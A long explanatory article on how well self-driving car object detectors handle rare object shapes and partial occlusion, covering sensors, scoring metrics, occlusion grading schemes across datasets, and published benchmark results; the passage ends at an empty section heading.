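# Whether perception models generalise to unusual object shapes and partial occlusion in autonomous driving

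## How a self-driving car detects objects, and what makes one unfamiliar

Object detection means finding and classifying the objects in a sensor's view. A self-driving car does this many times a second with a detector, a trained model that takes sensor data and returns a box around each object it finds, with a class (such as "vehicle" or "cyclist") and a confidence score. The model learns from recorded traffic in which people, or software trained on their work, have drawn the correct boxes. It does well on objects that resemble those in the recordings. But real roads also have objects that rarely appear in the recordings, and ordinary objects that are half hidden, for example behind a parked van. In both cases, researchers ask whether the detector generalises, meaning that what it learned carries over to inputs that differ from its training data.

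### From sensor readings to boxes

Most self-driving cars combine cameras with sensors that measure distance. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset of drives in Boston and Singapore and compared what each sensor contributes. A camera records colour, edges and light in a flat image, which helps identify an object but leaves its distance uncertain. Lidar sends out laser pulses and measures how far each one travels before a surface reflects it. The 3D points where the pulses hit form a lidar point cloud. Their positions are precise to about 2 cm for the lidar on the nuScenes cars, but the cloud is sparse and usually reaches only 50 to 150 m. Radar reaches 200 to 300 m and measures speed directly through the Doppler effect, but it produces even fewer points than lidar and locates objects less precisely.

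*Scalability in Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Sun, Kretzschmar and colleagues, 2019) introduced a second large collection, the Waymo Open Dataset, which records two more properties of each lidar return. Intensity is the strength of the returning pulse and depends partly on how reflective the surface is. Elongation is the stretching of the pulse, and a weak, very stretched return usually comes from dust, fog or rain. Neither property makes up for a lack of points. Points thin out quickly with distance, so a distant cyclist returns few of them even when nothing blocks the view. In nuScenes, a labelled object has up to 12,000 points at 3 m but at most about 100 at 80 m.

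*STELLAR* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a current detector from the robotaxi company Waymo with up to 500 million parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. The model first turns each input in a frame into a grid of the street seen from above. It sorts the lidar points into small cells and computes a list of numbers, called features, for each occupied cell. One network extracts features from the camera images, and another module projects them onto the same overhead grid. Separate encoders process radar data and a stored map of nearby surfaces. The model then joins the grids and passes them through a transformer, a network that relates the features in each cell to those in other cells. A final component separates foreground from background and returns a class and a box for each object it finds. Three numbers give the box's centre, three give its length, width and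 height, and one gives its heading.

STELLAR uses three earlier frames along with the current one. As the car and the traffic move, the sensors record an object from several angles. Li and colleagues combine lidar features over time so that the model can reconstruct the geometry of partly hidden objects.

The boxes then go to the rest of the car's software. *To New Beginnings* (Stratil, Fent et al., 2025), a survey of this software, describes the usual chain. A tracking module links detections of one object over time into a track, a record of its position and velocity. A prediction module estimates where the object will go, a planning module chooses a path for the car, and a control module steers and brakes. A detection error spreads because the later modules rely on the boxes. For example, if the box round a half-hidden cyclist jumps backwards as more of her comes into view, the tracker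 may compute the wrong speed for her. Some companies, including Wayve and NVIDIA, are moving to end-to-end systems that map sensor data directly to a driving path. These systems avoid losing information between modules, but they lack the explicit boxes that engineers could check for a missed cyclist.

### Training and scoring

During training, the detector proposes boxes for a recorded frame, and an algorithm measures how far they are from the labelled boxes and adjusts the detector's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Human annotators drew all the labels in the Waymo Open Dataset, including about 12 million boxes in lidar data alone. STELLAR trained on more than 50 million examples, too many for people to label, so Li and colleagues used a labelling model, itself trained on human labels, which can use future frames as well as past ones. They kept only labels to which that model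 gave a confidence of at least 0.3, then trained the detector further on 600,000 human-labelled segments. If the labelling model misses an unusual object, the detector gets no labelled example of it in the first stage, however often the cars have driven past it.

Researchers score a detector by comparing its boxes with labels it did not train on. The usual test of a match is intersection over union (IoU), the overlap of two boxes divided by the total area or volume they cover together. For example, a car 4 m long and 2 m wide covers 8 m² from above. If a van hides the car's rear half and the detector boxes only the visible half, its box covers 4 m², all inside the true box, so the IoU is 4/8, or 0.5. Many benchmarks require at least 0.7 for cars, so they would count the half-box as a false detection and the car as missed, even though the detector found something there.

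Precision is the share of returned boxes that are correct. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and the miss rate is the share that it does not find. All three depend on how confident a detection must be before it counts. Suppose a street holds four cyclists and the detector returns five boxes, in order of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
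|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.30 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

With a threshold of 0.5, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.75 and the miss rate is 0.25. Average precision (AP) removes the choice of threshold by averaging precision over all levels of recall. In the form that Sun and colleagues use,

AP = ∫₀¹ max{p(r′) : r′ ≥ r} dr,

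where p(r′) is the precision at recall r′. In the example the best precision is 1.00 up to a recall of 0.50, then 0.75 up to 0.75, and zero beyond, because no threshold brings back the fourth cyclist. AP is 0.50 × 1.00 + 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.69, which some publications print as 69. The mean over classes is mAP.

IoU penalises small position errors heavily when an object is thin. If the box for a bicycle 0.6 m wide is 0.6 m too far to one side, it has no overlap with the true box. For nuScenes, Caesar and colleagues therefore match boxes by the distance between their centres on the ground, and average the results for limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 m. This also affects how partly hidden objects are scored. The half-box in the car example has its centre 1 m from the true one, so it counts as a match at 2 and 4 m, and a separate measure records the error in size. AP values from nuScenes and the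 Waymo data are therefore not directly comparable.

### What makes an object unfamiliar

Discussions of "edge cases" often conflate problems with different causes. When a parked van partly hides a hatchback, the detector has learned from many other hatchbacks and lacks only evidence about this one. Jiang, Najibi and colleagues (2022), in *Improving the Intra-class Long-tail in 3D Detection via Rare Example Mining*, call such objects hard and distinguish them from rare ones. A hard object is inherently ambiguous, typically because something occludes it or few lidar points fall on it, and the researchers argue that more such examples would not help. A rare object is uncertain because the training data contain too few similar examples, so more data can help. The distinction seems to me slightly too sharp.

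Their detector used a single frame, whereas STELLAR uses earlier frames, which may show the hidden part unobstructed.

A flatbed trailer with a protruding ramp may be in full view and belong to the class "vehicle", yet still be unfamiliar to a model because few vehicles in the training data look like it. Jiang and colleagues describe such objects as "in-category, out-of-distribution". An out-of-distribution object is unlike those in the training distribution, which is the range and frequency of objects and scenes in the data the model learned from. The many rare shapes and sizes that share one class label are called the intra-class long tail.

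Strollers and road debris are rare as whole classes, so the detector may have a label for them but few examples. In nuScenes, the most common class has about 10,000 times as many labels as the least common. *Towards Long-Tailed 3D Detection* (2022) gives the example of children, who can be labelled as their own class or as a subclass of pedestrians. The label list therefore determines whether a child belongs to a rare class or is a rare shape within a common one.

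Some objects don't belong to any class on a detector's fixed list. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the examples of a dead animal on the road and an object flying towards the car. The detector can only misclassify such an object or miss it, and without a bounding box, the car may keep driving.

An overturned truck belongs to a common class, has an ordinary shape and isn't hidden, but its pose is strange. Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Strike (with) a Pose*, rendered 3D models of 30 traffic-related objects at random positions and rotations. An image classifier correctly named 83% of ordinary upright views but a median of only 3% of the random ones. Of the poses that fooled it, 75.5% also fooled YOLOv3, an object detector of the time. Random rotation produces many poses that no truck ever takes, so the 3% is a poor guide to how often a car would fail on the road. Ollikka, Abbas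 and Perin (2024), in *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, found that newer vision networks and most of the large vision-language models they tried were still brittle, with Gemini 1.5 as the exception. None of the models in either study was a self-driving car's own detector. In June 2020 a Tesla in Taiwan drove into a white truck that lay across a highway, and the driver said that Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, was on, according to Fox News' *Tesla smashes into overturned truck while on Autopilot, report says* (2020). The report does not establish what the car's detector returned.

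A bicycle with a large load combines partial occlusion with a rare shape. Boxes or bags cover the frame and perhaps the wheels, which are the parts that best identify it as a bicycle, and the cargo also changes its outline. Solving one of these problems would still leave the other. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a review of camera-based detection, reports both effects for people with strollers, umbrellas, cardboard boxes or luggage. The objects deform the outline of the body and cover its core, and detectors often misclassify the person or treat both person and object as background. This evidence concerns people on foot, so applying it to bicycles is an inference, though a modest one.

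Even ordinary bicycles can be hard to detect. In the 2019 nuScenes tests, a lidar detector reached an average precision (AP) of 1.1% for bicycles and a camera detector 24.5%, partly because thin tubes reflect few lidar pulses. Lidar detectors have improved greatly since then. In Li and colleagues' comparison, CenterPoint, a model from 2021, scores 76.8 for cyclists on the Waymo data, though the results are not directly comparable because a rider adds reflective surface and the rule for matching detections to objects is different. A person walking beside a bicycle, like the woman killed by an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, doesn't have the usual outline of either a cyclist or a pedestrian.

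### Interpolation, extrapolation and the average

If the training data contain cars 4 m and 5 m long, the detector must interpolate between learned cases to handle a 4.5 m car, and extrapolate beyond them to handle a 15 m vehicle. Training shapes the model's output only where there are data, so nothing guarantees a sensible answer outside that range. Real objects vary in many properties besides length, and an object can be within the usual range on every property and still be a new combination. For example, bicycles and large boxes are both common, but a bicycle behind a large box is uncommon.

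Jiang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a vehicle is to a detector. They took the features that the detector computes for each vehicle and trained a second model, a normalizing flow, to estimate how densely the training examples cluster around those features. They defined the rareness of an object x as −log p(x), where p(x) is the estimated density. Recall fell markedly as rareness rose. The flow gave nearly identical densities to the training and validation sets, which means that a validation set of this kind mainly tests interpolation. It gave lower densities to vehicles recorded in another region in mostly rainy weather.

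Adding training examples does not always bring similar new cases within the range of what a model has learned. Alcorn and colleagues added the misclassified poses of their 30 objects to the training data, but the classifier still failed to generalise well to other objects of the same classes. A set of more than 30 objects might have worked better.

Rare shapes have little effect on a detector's average score, even when it detects them poorly. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, a detector trained on human labels had an AP of 0.895 for all vehicles, 0.900 for those between 3 and 7 m, and 0.602 for those above 7 m. Vehicles of regular size made up 96% of the total. Treating AP as a plain mean, which is only roughly correct, raising the AP for large vehicles to 0.900 would increase the overall figure by about 0.01. When machine-made labels replaced most of the human ones, performance on common vehicles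 stayed level, but AP for large vehicles fell from about 0.60 to 0.44. Rare classes can also be left out of the score entirely, as in nuScenes, which has labels for 23 classes but computes its mAP over 10.

Average scores also obscure the effect of occlusion. The Waymo benchmark has two levels of difficulty, and the harder level includes all the objects of the easier one. CenterPoint's AP for vehicles is 76.4 on the easier level and 68.7 on the harder one, and it is presumably lower still on the added objects alone. Difficulty depends on the annotators' judgement and the object's statistics, so the harder level does not isolate occlusion. Some other datasets do isolate it, by grouping objects into occlusion bands. In nuScenes, annotators label an object only if at least one lidar or radar point falls on it, so failing to detect a cyclist completely hidden by a van does not count as a miss.

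Both kinds of averaging can hide a detector's failure to recognise the loaded bicycle. The 67,000 cyclist boxes in the Waymo lidar data come from only 620 cyclist tracks. If five of those cyclists carried loads big enough to cover the bicycle's frame, and a detector missed all five throughout, its recall for cyclists would fall by less than one percentage point, assuming that all the cyclists appear in about the same number of lidar frames.

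## How occlusion is graded and how far detection falls with it

To measure how much occlusion reduces detection, researchers first have to sort objects by how much of them is hidden. Each of the large driving datasets uses its own scale for this, so a pedestrian who counts as heavily occluded in one may count as only partly occluded in another.

### Four datasets, four scales

KITTI, an early dataset from a single German city, relies on annotators to judge how occluded an object is. *Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) lists its codes for pedestrians as 0 for fully visible, 1 for partly occluded, 2 for largely occluded and 3 for unknown. The codes have no percentage thresholds, so two annotators can disagree about where partly occluded becomes largely occluded.

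*CityPersons* (Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, 2017) measures occlusion by comparing two boxes around each pedestrian. It contains about 35,000 labelled people in 5,000 street images from 27 cities. For each pedestrian, an annotator draws a line from the top of the head to the midpoint between the feet, estimating either end if something covers it. Software turns the line into a full-body box whose width is always 0.41 times its height. A second box fits tightly around the person's visible pixels. The visible share is the tight box's area divided by the full box's area. Zhang et al. call this the occlusion ratio, but the hidden share is one minus it. Pedestrians with at most 35% hidden belong to the "reasonable" subset, on which most researchers compare their detectors, and the rest belong to the "heavy" subset.

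Comparing the two boxes can overstate or understate how much of a pedestrian is visible. If a barrier covers a man's waist and thighs but leaves his head and shins in view, the tight box still stretches from head to foot, and he counts as almost fully visible. A woman 170 pixels tall has a full box 70 pixels wide. If she stands with her arms at her sides and is only 45 pixels wide, the tight box fills 64% of the full one, and she is left out of the "reasonable" subset even though nothing is hiding her. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025, written in 2022) shows that the subset leaves out some pedestrians who stand directly in front of the car.

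The nuScenes tutorial defines visibility as the fraction of an object's pixels visible across the six camera images, so the grade describes only the camera view. The lidar sits higher on the car and may have a clear line over an obstacle that blocks the cameras. *ePose* (2021) describes a camera-only model that detected almost nothing after training on nuScenes. Debugging turned up many boxes around objects completely hidden in the images.

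The Waymo Open Dataset's main scores use only the two difficulty levels described earlier, not an occlusion scale, and a distant car in full view may be assigned to the harder level.

| Dataset | Basis of the grade | Grades | Usual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | Annotator's judgement | Fully visible, partly occluded, largely occluded, unknown | AP, matching by IoU |
| CityPersons | Visible box divided by full-body box | "Reasonable" up to 35% hidden, "heavy" above | Log-average miss rate |
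| nuScenes | Share of pixels visible to six cameras | Visibility level | mAP, matching by centre distance |
| Waymo | Annotator's judgement and object statistics | Two difficulty levels, the harder including the easier | AP, matching by IoU |

Papers define occlusion levels differently even for the same dataset. Feifel and colleagues include pedestrians who are up to completely hidden in the "heavy" subset of CityPersons. *Semantic Head Enhanced Pedestrian Detection in a Crowd* (2019) and *Mask-Guided Attention Network for Occluded Pedestrian Detection* (2019) both cut it off at 80% hidden, and Gilroy, Glavin and colleagues (2022), in *An Objective Method for Pedestrian Occlusion Level Classification*, put the limit at 75%. The hardest pedestrians therefore count in some published scores and not in others. Labels also differ between datasets. *CrowdHuman* (2018), which introduced a dataset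 of dense crowds, uses "heavy" only for people more than 70% hidden, so a half-hidden pedestrian who is heavy in CityPersons would be partial in CrowdHuman.

The scores differ too. The log-average miss rate used for CityPersons starts from the number of false detections a detector makes per image. The evaluator lowers the confidence threshold until this number reaches 0.01, then repeats the step at nine points, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, up to 1 false detection per image. With MRᵢ as the miss rate at point i, the score is

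LAMR = exp((1/9) Σ ln MRᵢ),

the geometric mean of the nine miss rates. Nothing converts this into an AP from KITTI or an mAP from nuScenes. The nuScenes evaluation also has range limits, which *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) lists as 50 m for vehicles, 40 m for pedestrians and two-wheelers and 30 m for cones and barriers. Anything beyond them, hidden or not, has no effect on the score.

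A higher score on one dataset may not indicate the better detector. Onyenweaku and colleagues trained the same camera model on KITTI and on CityPersons. On their own test images, the KITTI version scored an AP of 0.88 and the CityPersons version 0.72. On 350 street images from Lagos, which neither had seen, the KITTI version fell to 0.45 while the CityPersons version reached 0.74. The datasets differ in size, crowding, geography and camera, so the experiment does not isolate the cause, but it does show that a high KITTI score is weak evidence of accuracy elsewhere.

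### Grading by visible body parts

Gilroy and colleagues proposed a scale that estimates how much of the body is hidden and takes the annotator's guess out of it. Their software works in three steps:

1. A keypoint detector, a network that locates joints and facial features, marks 17 points on each pedestrian: the nose, and both eyes, ears, shoulders, elbows, wrists, hips, knees and ankles. It gives each point a visibility score.
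2. The software drops points whose score is below a threshold. It then compares the rest with a mask, the set of pixels that a second network, Mask R-CNN, assigns to that pedestrian. A point outside the mask counts as hidden. This helps when the first network has guessed at a knee that is really behind somebody else.
3. The software groups the visible points into body parts, each with a fixed share of the body's surface, and adds up the shares.

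The shares come from the "rule of nines", which doctors use to estimate how much of a patient's skin a burn covers. Gilroy and colleagues adapted the rule because a photograph shows only one side of the body.

| Body part | Share of surface | Points that must be visible |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 9% | Nose, eyes or ears |
| Upper torso | 18% | Both shoulders |
| Each upper arm | 4.5% | Shoulder and elbow |
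| Each lower arm | 4.5% | Elbow and wrist |
| Lower torso | 18% | Both hips |
| Each upper leg | 9% | Hip and knee |
| Each lower leg | 9% | Knee and ankle |

Suppose a parked car hides a woman from just above the knees down. Because her knees and ankles are out of sight, all four leg parts count as hidden and she is graded 36% occluded, although most of her thighs still show. If the car also covers her hips, the lower torso counts as hidden too and her grade rises to 54%. These steps make the scale coarse for any one person, but the same image always gets the same grade.

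To check their grades against pixel measurements, Gilroy and colleagues took 200 images that included people walking, running and cycling. They measured the area of each person's mask in the unobstructed picture, pasted an obstacle over part of the person, and measured the area still visible. Their grades matched these measurements more closely than the CityPersons method did. However, the check is not fully independent, because Mask R-CNN supplied the reference measurements and is also part of the grading software. The software can also miss a pedestrian entirely when the image is blurred or the person's outline blends into the background. It grades only human bodies, so for someone riding a loaded bicycle, it could estimate how much of the rider is hidden but not how much of the bicycle the load covers.

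### Seven detectors from fully visible to 99% hidden

*The Impact of Partial Occlusion on Pedestrian Detectability* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) used this scale to test seven detectors on 820 people in 724 images. The people were sorted into ten bands, from 0–9% to 90–99% hidden, with at least 55 in each. Some images showed natural occlusion, and in others the researchers had pasted an obstacle over a fully visible person. All seven detectors were trained on COCO, a general collection of photographs, with no further training on traffic.

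There were three kinds of detector. A two-stage detector first proposes regions that may contain an object, then classifies them. A one-stage detector locates and classifies objects in a single pass over the image. CenterNet finds each object's centre point and estimates the size of the box from there. The mAP in the table is an average over IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95, so tighter boxes score higher.

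| Detector | Kind | Overall mAP | Behaviour as occlusion grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterNet | Centre point | 0.533 | Highest mAP up to 80% hidden |
| SSDlite | One-stage | 0.464 | Still finds many people at high levels, with very many false detections |
| SSD | One-stage | 0.412 | Same pattern, slightly worse at almost every level |
| Mask R-CNN | Two-stage | 0.411 | Highest mAP above 80% hidden |
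| R-FCN | Two-stage | 0.411 | Better than SSD above 60% hidden |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 0.398 | Finds fewer people than Mask R-CNN above 40% hidden, with about a quarter of the false detections |
| RetinaNet | One-stage | 0.361 | Finds markedly fewer people from 30% hidden |

Accuracy fell for all the detectors as more of the person was hidden. For most, the number of people found began to drop sharply once more than half the body was hidden. For SSD and SSDlite, this drop came latest, at about 60%, but they made roughly 100 times as many false detections as Faster R-CNN and R-FCN. In one image of a partly hidden pedestrian, Faster R-CNN returned four boxes, including a correct one with a confidence of 88%. SSD returned 84 boxes, and its one correct box had a confidence of about 20%. A car's planner could hardly use that box, because any confidence threshold low enough to keep it would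 also let in many false detections.

Gilroy and colleagues also tested whether detectors do better on partly hidden people when the head is visible. They ran three of the detectors separately on the 568 people whose heads were in view and on the other 252, and accuracy fell with occlusion in both groups. A visible head gave these detectors no special advantage, although most drivers would immediately recognise a head above a car roof as a person.

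These results date from 2022 and the models are older still, and a network may process pasted obstacles differently from real ones. However, the test isolates occlusion well. When the same researchers ran the detectors on KITTI, accuracy again fell from one occlusion code to the next, but distance and lighting also varied with the code, so they could not attribute the fall to occlusion alone.

### Scores from 2025 and 2026

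Onyenweaku and colleagues trained YOLOv8x, a widely used camera detector, on KITTI and tested it on pedestrians from the same dataset. It missed 3% of those in full view, 10% of the partly occluded and 27% of the largely occluded, a ninefold increase in the miss rate even without a change of dataset.

Some of the boxes it did return were also too short. The typical box had the right height at every occlusion level, but 15% of the boxes for largely occluded people were more than a tenth too short, compared with 1% for visible people. A camera system that judges distance from a pedestrian's apparent height would place a person with a short box too far away.

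The test set is small. The researchers counted people coded "unknown" as heavily occluded, and even so the detections for that group came from only 107 individuals. The occluded pedestrians were also farther from the camera on average (16.9 m against 13.2 m), so distance may account for part of the gap. Pose may also matter. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025) tested detectors trained on CityPersons and found that hiding any body joint significantly raised the miss rate. A typical case was a person behind a parked car with only the head and upper body visible. The detectors also missed people more often when they stood with their legs together or were seen from the side. Someone waiting between parked cars to cross the road may be partly hidden, side-on to the camera and standing with their legs together.

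YOLOv8x used only single camera images. A robotaxi's detector, with lidar and several frames, would probably miss fewer of the same people.

The CityPersons scores that Feifel and colleagues collected are now dated, but they show how wide the gap was between the "reasonable" and "heavy" subsets. The best detector on their list, F2DNet from 2022, had a log-average miss rate of 8.7% on the reasonable subset and 32.6% on the heavy one. CSP, from 2019, had 11.0% and 49.3%. The heavy miss rate had therefore fallen by a third in three years, but it was still nearly four times the rate on the reasonable subset. *DensePed-Lite* (2026), which describes a newer detector for crowds, shows example images where the detector finds people behind obstacles and at the edge of the picture whom its baseline misses. The paper attributes its gains in recall mainly to such cases, but selected images can't establish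 a miss rate.

For vehicles and pedestrians together, the most detailed recent result is for FAOD, a detector that combines cameras and lidar. It estimates how visible each object is and fills in missing features from whichever sensor has the better view. In *Robust Occluded Object Detection in Multimodal Autonomous Driving* (2026), its developers compared it with four other detectors on the nuScenes validation set, in three tiers of visibility:

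| Tier | FAOD | Best of the four | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 75% visible | 71.0 | 70.0 | 69.25 |
| 25–75% visible | 63.0 | 58.0 | 56.5 |
| Less than 25% visible | 53.0 | 46.0 | 44.25 |

The scores are mAP in percent. FAOD loses 18 points from the top tier to the bottom tier, while the other four lose between 23 and 26. Its advertised gain of 8.75 points on heavily occluded objects is its lead over the mean of the other four, and its lead over the best of them is 7.0 points. The largest version of FAOD takes 94.7 milliseconds per frame on a desktop graphics card. A medium version takes about 39% less time but scores 2.8 points lower in the bottom tier.

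The tiers are the developers' own and differ from the visibility levels that come with nuScenes. They define an object's visibility as

v = γ · v_img + (1 − γ) · v_pc,

where v_img is the visible share of its pixels, v_pc is the number of lidar points on it divided by the number one would expect without an obstacle, and γ is a weight between 0 and 1. Say the cameras see 10% of a cyclist's pixels but the lidar returns half the expected points. With γ at 0.5 she is 30% visible and falls into the middle tier. With γ at 0.9 she is 14% visible and falls into the bottom one. Objects on which the two sensors disagree can therefore change tiers with a setting, and no other published score uses quite this division. The mAP also averages over classes, so it doesn't show whether a hidden car fares better than a hidden pedestrian.

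AP for an occlusion level also depends on which false detections the evaluator chooses to count, because a false detection matches no real object and so has no true occlusion level. Recall and miss rate do not require this choice, so the KITTI miss rates seem to be firmer evidence of how often a detector overlooks an occluded person, even though KITTI's occlusion codes are crude.

### People as the standard

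These scores already compare detectors with people, but the comparison favours people. Human annotators had marked every pedestrian that YOLOv8x missed. In CityPersons, they estimated the positions of hidden heads and feet, and where they could not tell whether a person was present, they marked an "ignore region", which does not count in the score. The benchmark therefore excludes many of the cases that people could not judge and counts their answers as correct on the rest, so a detector can at best match them.

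A miss rate of 27% therefore measures how far a detector falls short of a careful person with a still image and plenty of time. A driver has a moving scene and perhaps half a second, and would surely miss some of those pedestrians too. The figure doesn't show whether the car or the driver would miss more, which would take a test in which both see the same images for the same short time. Ollikka, Abbas and Perin compared people and models directly, but on unusual poses rather than hidden objects.

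### When the sensor itself is blocked

Researchers also use "occlusion" for dirt on a camera lens or fog that absorbs lidar pulses, which is a different problem from one object blocking another. A parked van hides one side of a cyclist without affecting the rest of the scene. Mud on the lens degrades whatever lies behind it, and fog thins out the whole point cloud. The difference matters most for a car with several sensors. A van that hides the cyclist from the camera will often hide her from the lidar too, because the two sensors are mounted close together, whereas mud on the camera doesn't affect the lidar.

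Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, simulated blocked sensors on nuScenes. BEVFusion is a detector that, like STELLAR, joins camera and lidar features on an overhead grid. The researchers blurred patches of the camera images, using the shapes of real dirt on lenses, and deleted lidar points at random. They did not retrain the detector. With the camera alone, mAP fell from 35.6 to 20.9. With both sensors and only the camera blocked, it fell from 68.5 to 65.7. Removing lidar points had these effects:

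| Lidar points removed | mAP, lidar alone | mAP, lidar and clean camera |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7 | 68.5 |
| 30% | 62.6 | 67.3 |
| 60% | 56.9 | 64.0 |
| 70% | 54.7 | 62.9 |
| 80% | 48.1 | 59.1 |
| 90% | 34.1 | 50.1 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that the combined model relies more on lidar than on the camera. The scores for each sensor alone on clean data support that. The headline comparison is less fair, because it compares moderate camera blur with the loss of 90% of lidar points. With 60% of the points removed, the combined model loses about 7% of its mAP, not much more than the 4% it loses when the camera is dirty.

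The table does not show how detection falls as more of an object is hidden, because deleting lidar points at random affects the whole object rather than one part of it. If 100 points fall on a car and the researchers delete 90 at random, the remaining ten are still scattered over the whole car and outline its full length. If a van hides the front half, perhaps 50 points remain, but they are all on the rear and don't show where the front of the car is. The detector may therefore draw a less accurate box around the second car, even though it has five times as many points.

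The same group released its simulations as a dataset called Occluded nuScenes (Kumar, Brophy and colleagues, 2025, *Descriptor*). The camera images include simulated dirt, water, scratches and haze. For radar, users can switch off one of the five units, delete points or add noise to the points' positions. For lidar, they can delete points at random, on one whole side of the car, or within a chosen angle. In the group's own check, BEVFusion's mAP fell from 56.6 to 48.6, a loss of 14%. The scores of two other models, which label areas of an overhead map rather than return boxes, fell by 15% and 28%.

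Deleting all the points within an angle comes closest to how a parked van blocks the view, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using it to simulate this. But it removes everything in that direction, including the van. In real traffic the van returns plenty of points, and a detector can learn that someone may be standing behind it. Kumar and colleagues say that their simulations only approximate real faults and that the extreme settings are stress tests.

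### What an average does with hidden objects

Suppose that 90% of the objects in a test are in clear view, 8% are partly hidden and 2% are heavily hidden, and that a detector finds 95%, 80% and 40% of them respectively. Its overall recall is

0.90 × 95% + 0.08 × 80% + 0.02 × 40% = 85.5% + 6.4% + 0.8% = 92.7%.

The detector misses most of the heavily hidden objects, but this barely lowers overall recall. If it missed all of them, overall recall would still be 91.9%. Doubling recall for this group to 80% would raise the total to 93.5%, but so would improving recall for clear objects from 95% to 95.9%. A team that optimises only overall recall therefore has little reason to attempt the harder task of detecting more of the heavily hidden objects.

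The average also depends on the mix of objects in the test. The KITTI images that Gilroy and colleagues used contain 1,669 fully visible people, 236 partly occluded ones and 208 in the most occluded group. With the miss rates that Onyenweaku and colleagues measured, this mix gives an overall recall of about 94%. CityPersons is more crowded. On the scale used in *CrowdHuman*, 47% of its people are at most 30% hidden, 24% are between 30% and 70% hidden, and 29% are more than 70% hidden. With the same three miss rates, this mix gives an overall recall of about 88%, six points lower for the same detector. The second figure is only an illustration because the bands do not match KITTI's codes exactly.

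The CityPersons score that researchers quote most covers only the "reasonable" subset, which leaves out the roughly 30% of pedestrians who are heavily occluded, so it does not show how well detectors find them. The score also excludes cyclists, because Zhang, Benenson and Schiele labelled riders as a separate group and the evaluation ignores detections that match them.

Sorting pedestrians by occlusion alone groups distant people with equally occluded people directly in front of the car. Feifel and colleagues therefore propose to sort pedestrians by what hides them (other people, objects, or both) and, if they are clearly visible, by whether the car could still stop in time. For a car at 30 km/h on a slippery road, they calculate a stopping distance of 22 m, including a margin. A person at that distance is about 190 pixels tall in their images, so they count anyone in clear view who is at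 least that tall as foreground. However, this scheme puts a partly hidden pedestrian at 10 m in an occlusion group with people much farther away, rather than in the foreground group.

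## Why a hidden part misleads a detector, and how models infer what is missing

When a parked van hides the back half of a cyclist, the detector loses the evidence from that half. It can also make errors that this loss does not explain, such as treating the van's pixels as a sign that no cyclist is there, drawing a box around only her front half, or detecting her and then deleting her box as a duplicate of another rider's. These errors arise at different stages of detection, so fixing one may not fix the others.

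### What goes wrong inside the detector

Lidar never records a whole object, even when nothing stands in front of it. *Behind the Curtain* (Xu, Zhong and Neumann, 2022) attributes the gaps in KITTI's point clouds to three causes. A nearer object can block the laser pulses, some materials and surface angles return no pulse, and the near side of every object blocks its far side.

To measure how much these gaps affect detection, Xu and colleagues filled them with points from similar cars, then trained and tested a lidar detector called PV-RCNN on the repaired data. With all the gaps filled, AP for cars rose above 99% at every occlusion level. The result is only limited evidence that missing shape causes nearly all of the detector's errors, because the test made cars too easy to detect. The researchers used the labelled boxes to place the extra points and added them only to real cars, so a complete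 shell of points marked every car and nothing else.

Where a van hides part of a cyclist, the camera image contains the van's pixels, and the detector computes features from those as it does from any others. Kortylewski, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured the effect on image classifiers, which name the object in a picture but do not draw a box around it. They trained standard networks on unobstructed vehicles, then covered 40–60% of each test vehicle. A network called ResNeXt named 94.5% of the vehicles correctly when they were covered with plain white boxes, but only 76.7% when they were covered with cut-out pictures of other objects. Two other networks showed the same pattern. About the same share of the vehicle was visible in both tests, so the covering objects' own features probably caused most of the difference.

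Occlusion also makes the box harder to place. A detector learns to find the sides of a box from edges in the image, and where a van covers the cyclist's outline, the nearest strong edge belongs to the van. Kortylewski and colleagues found that the performance of Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector, dropped by 59.9% from unobstructed vehicles to strongly occluded ones, even after training on images with patches cut out. They suspect that the first stage proposes inaccurate regions and the second misclassifies even the accurate ones. The problem seems milder for KITTI's pedestrians, since only a minority of the boxes came out too short.

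The last error happens after the detector has found the object. Detectors usually return several boxes for each object, and many remove the extra ones by non-maximum suppression. This step keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box of the same class whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold, and repeats with the next most confident remaining box. Because it uses only class, confidence and overlap, it can delete the box of a second person who stands close behind the first as if it were a duplicate. Suppose two pedestrians have equally tall boxes, each 40 pixels wide, and one box is 10 pixels to the right of the other. The boxes share 30 pixels of width and together cover 50, so their IoU is 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector deletes the less confident box, usually the one around the person behind.

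For two equally tall boxes of width w whose centres are a distance d apart, with d less than w,

IoU = (w − d) / (w + d).

At a threshold of 0.5, both boxes are kept only if d is at least a third of w, or about 13 pixels here. Raising the threshold to 0.7 would keep the second pedestrian's box, but it would also keep more duplicate boxes around single people. A box drawn around only the visible 10-pixel strip would also be kept, because it would not overlap the first box, but it would be a quarter of the person's true width. The problem is much smaller for detectors that compare boxes on an overhead grid, because two people cannot stand on the same patch of ground.

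### The loaded bicycle

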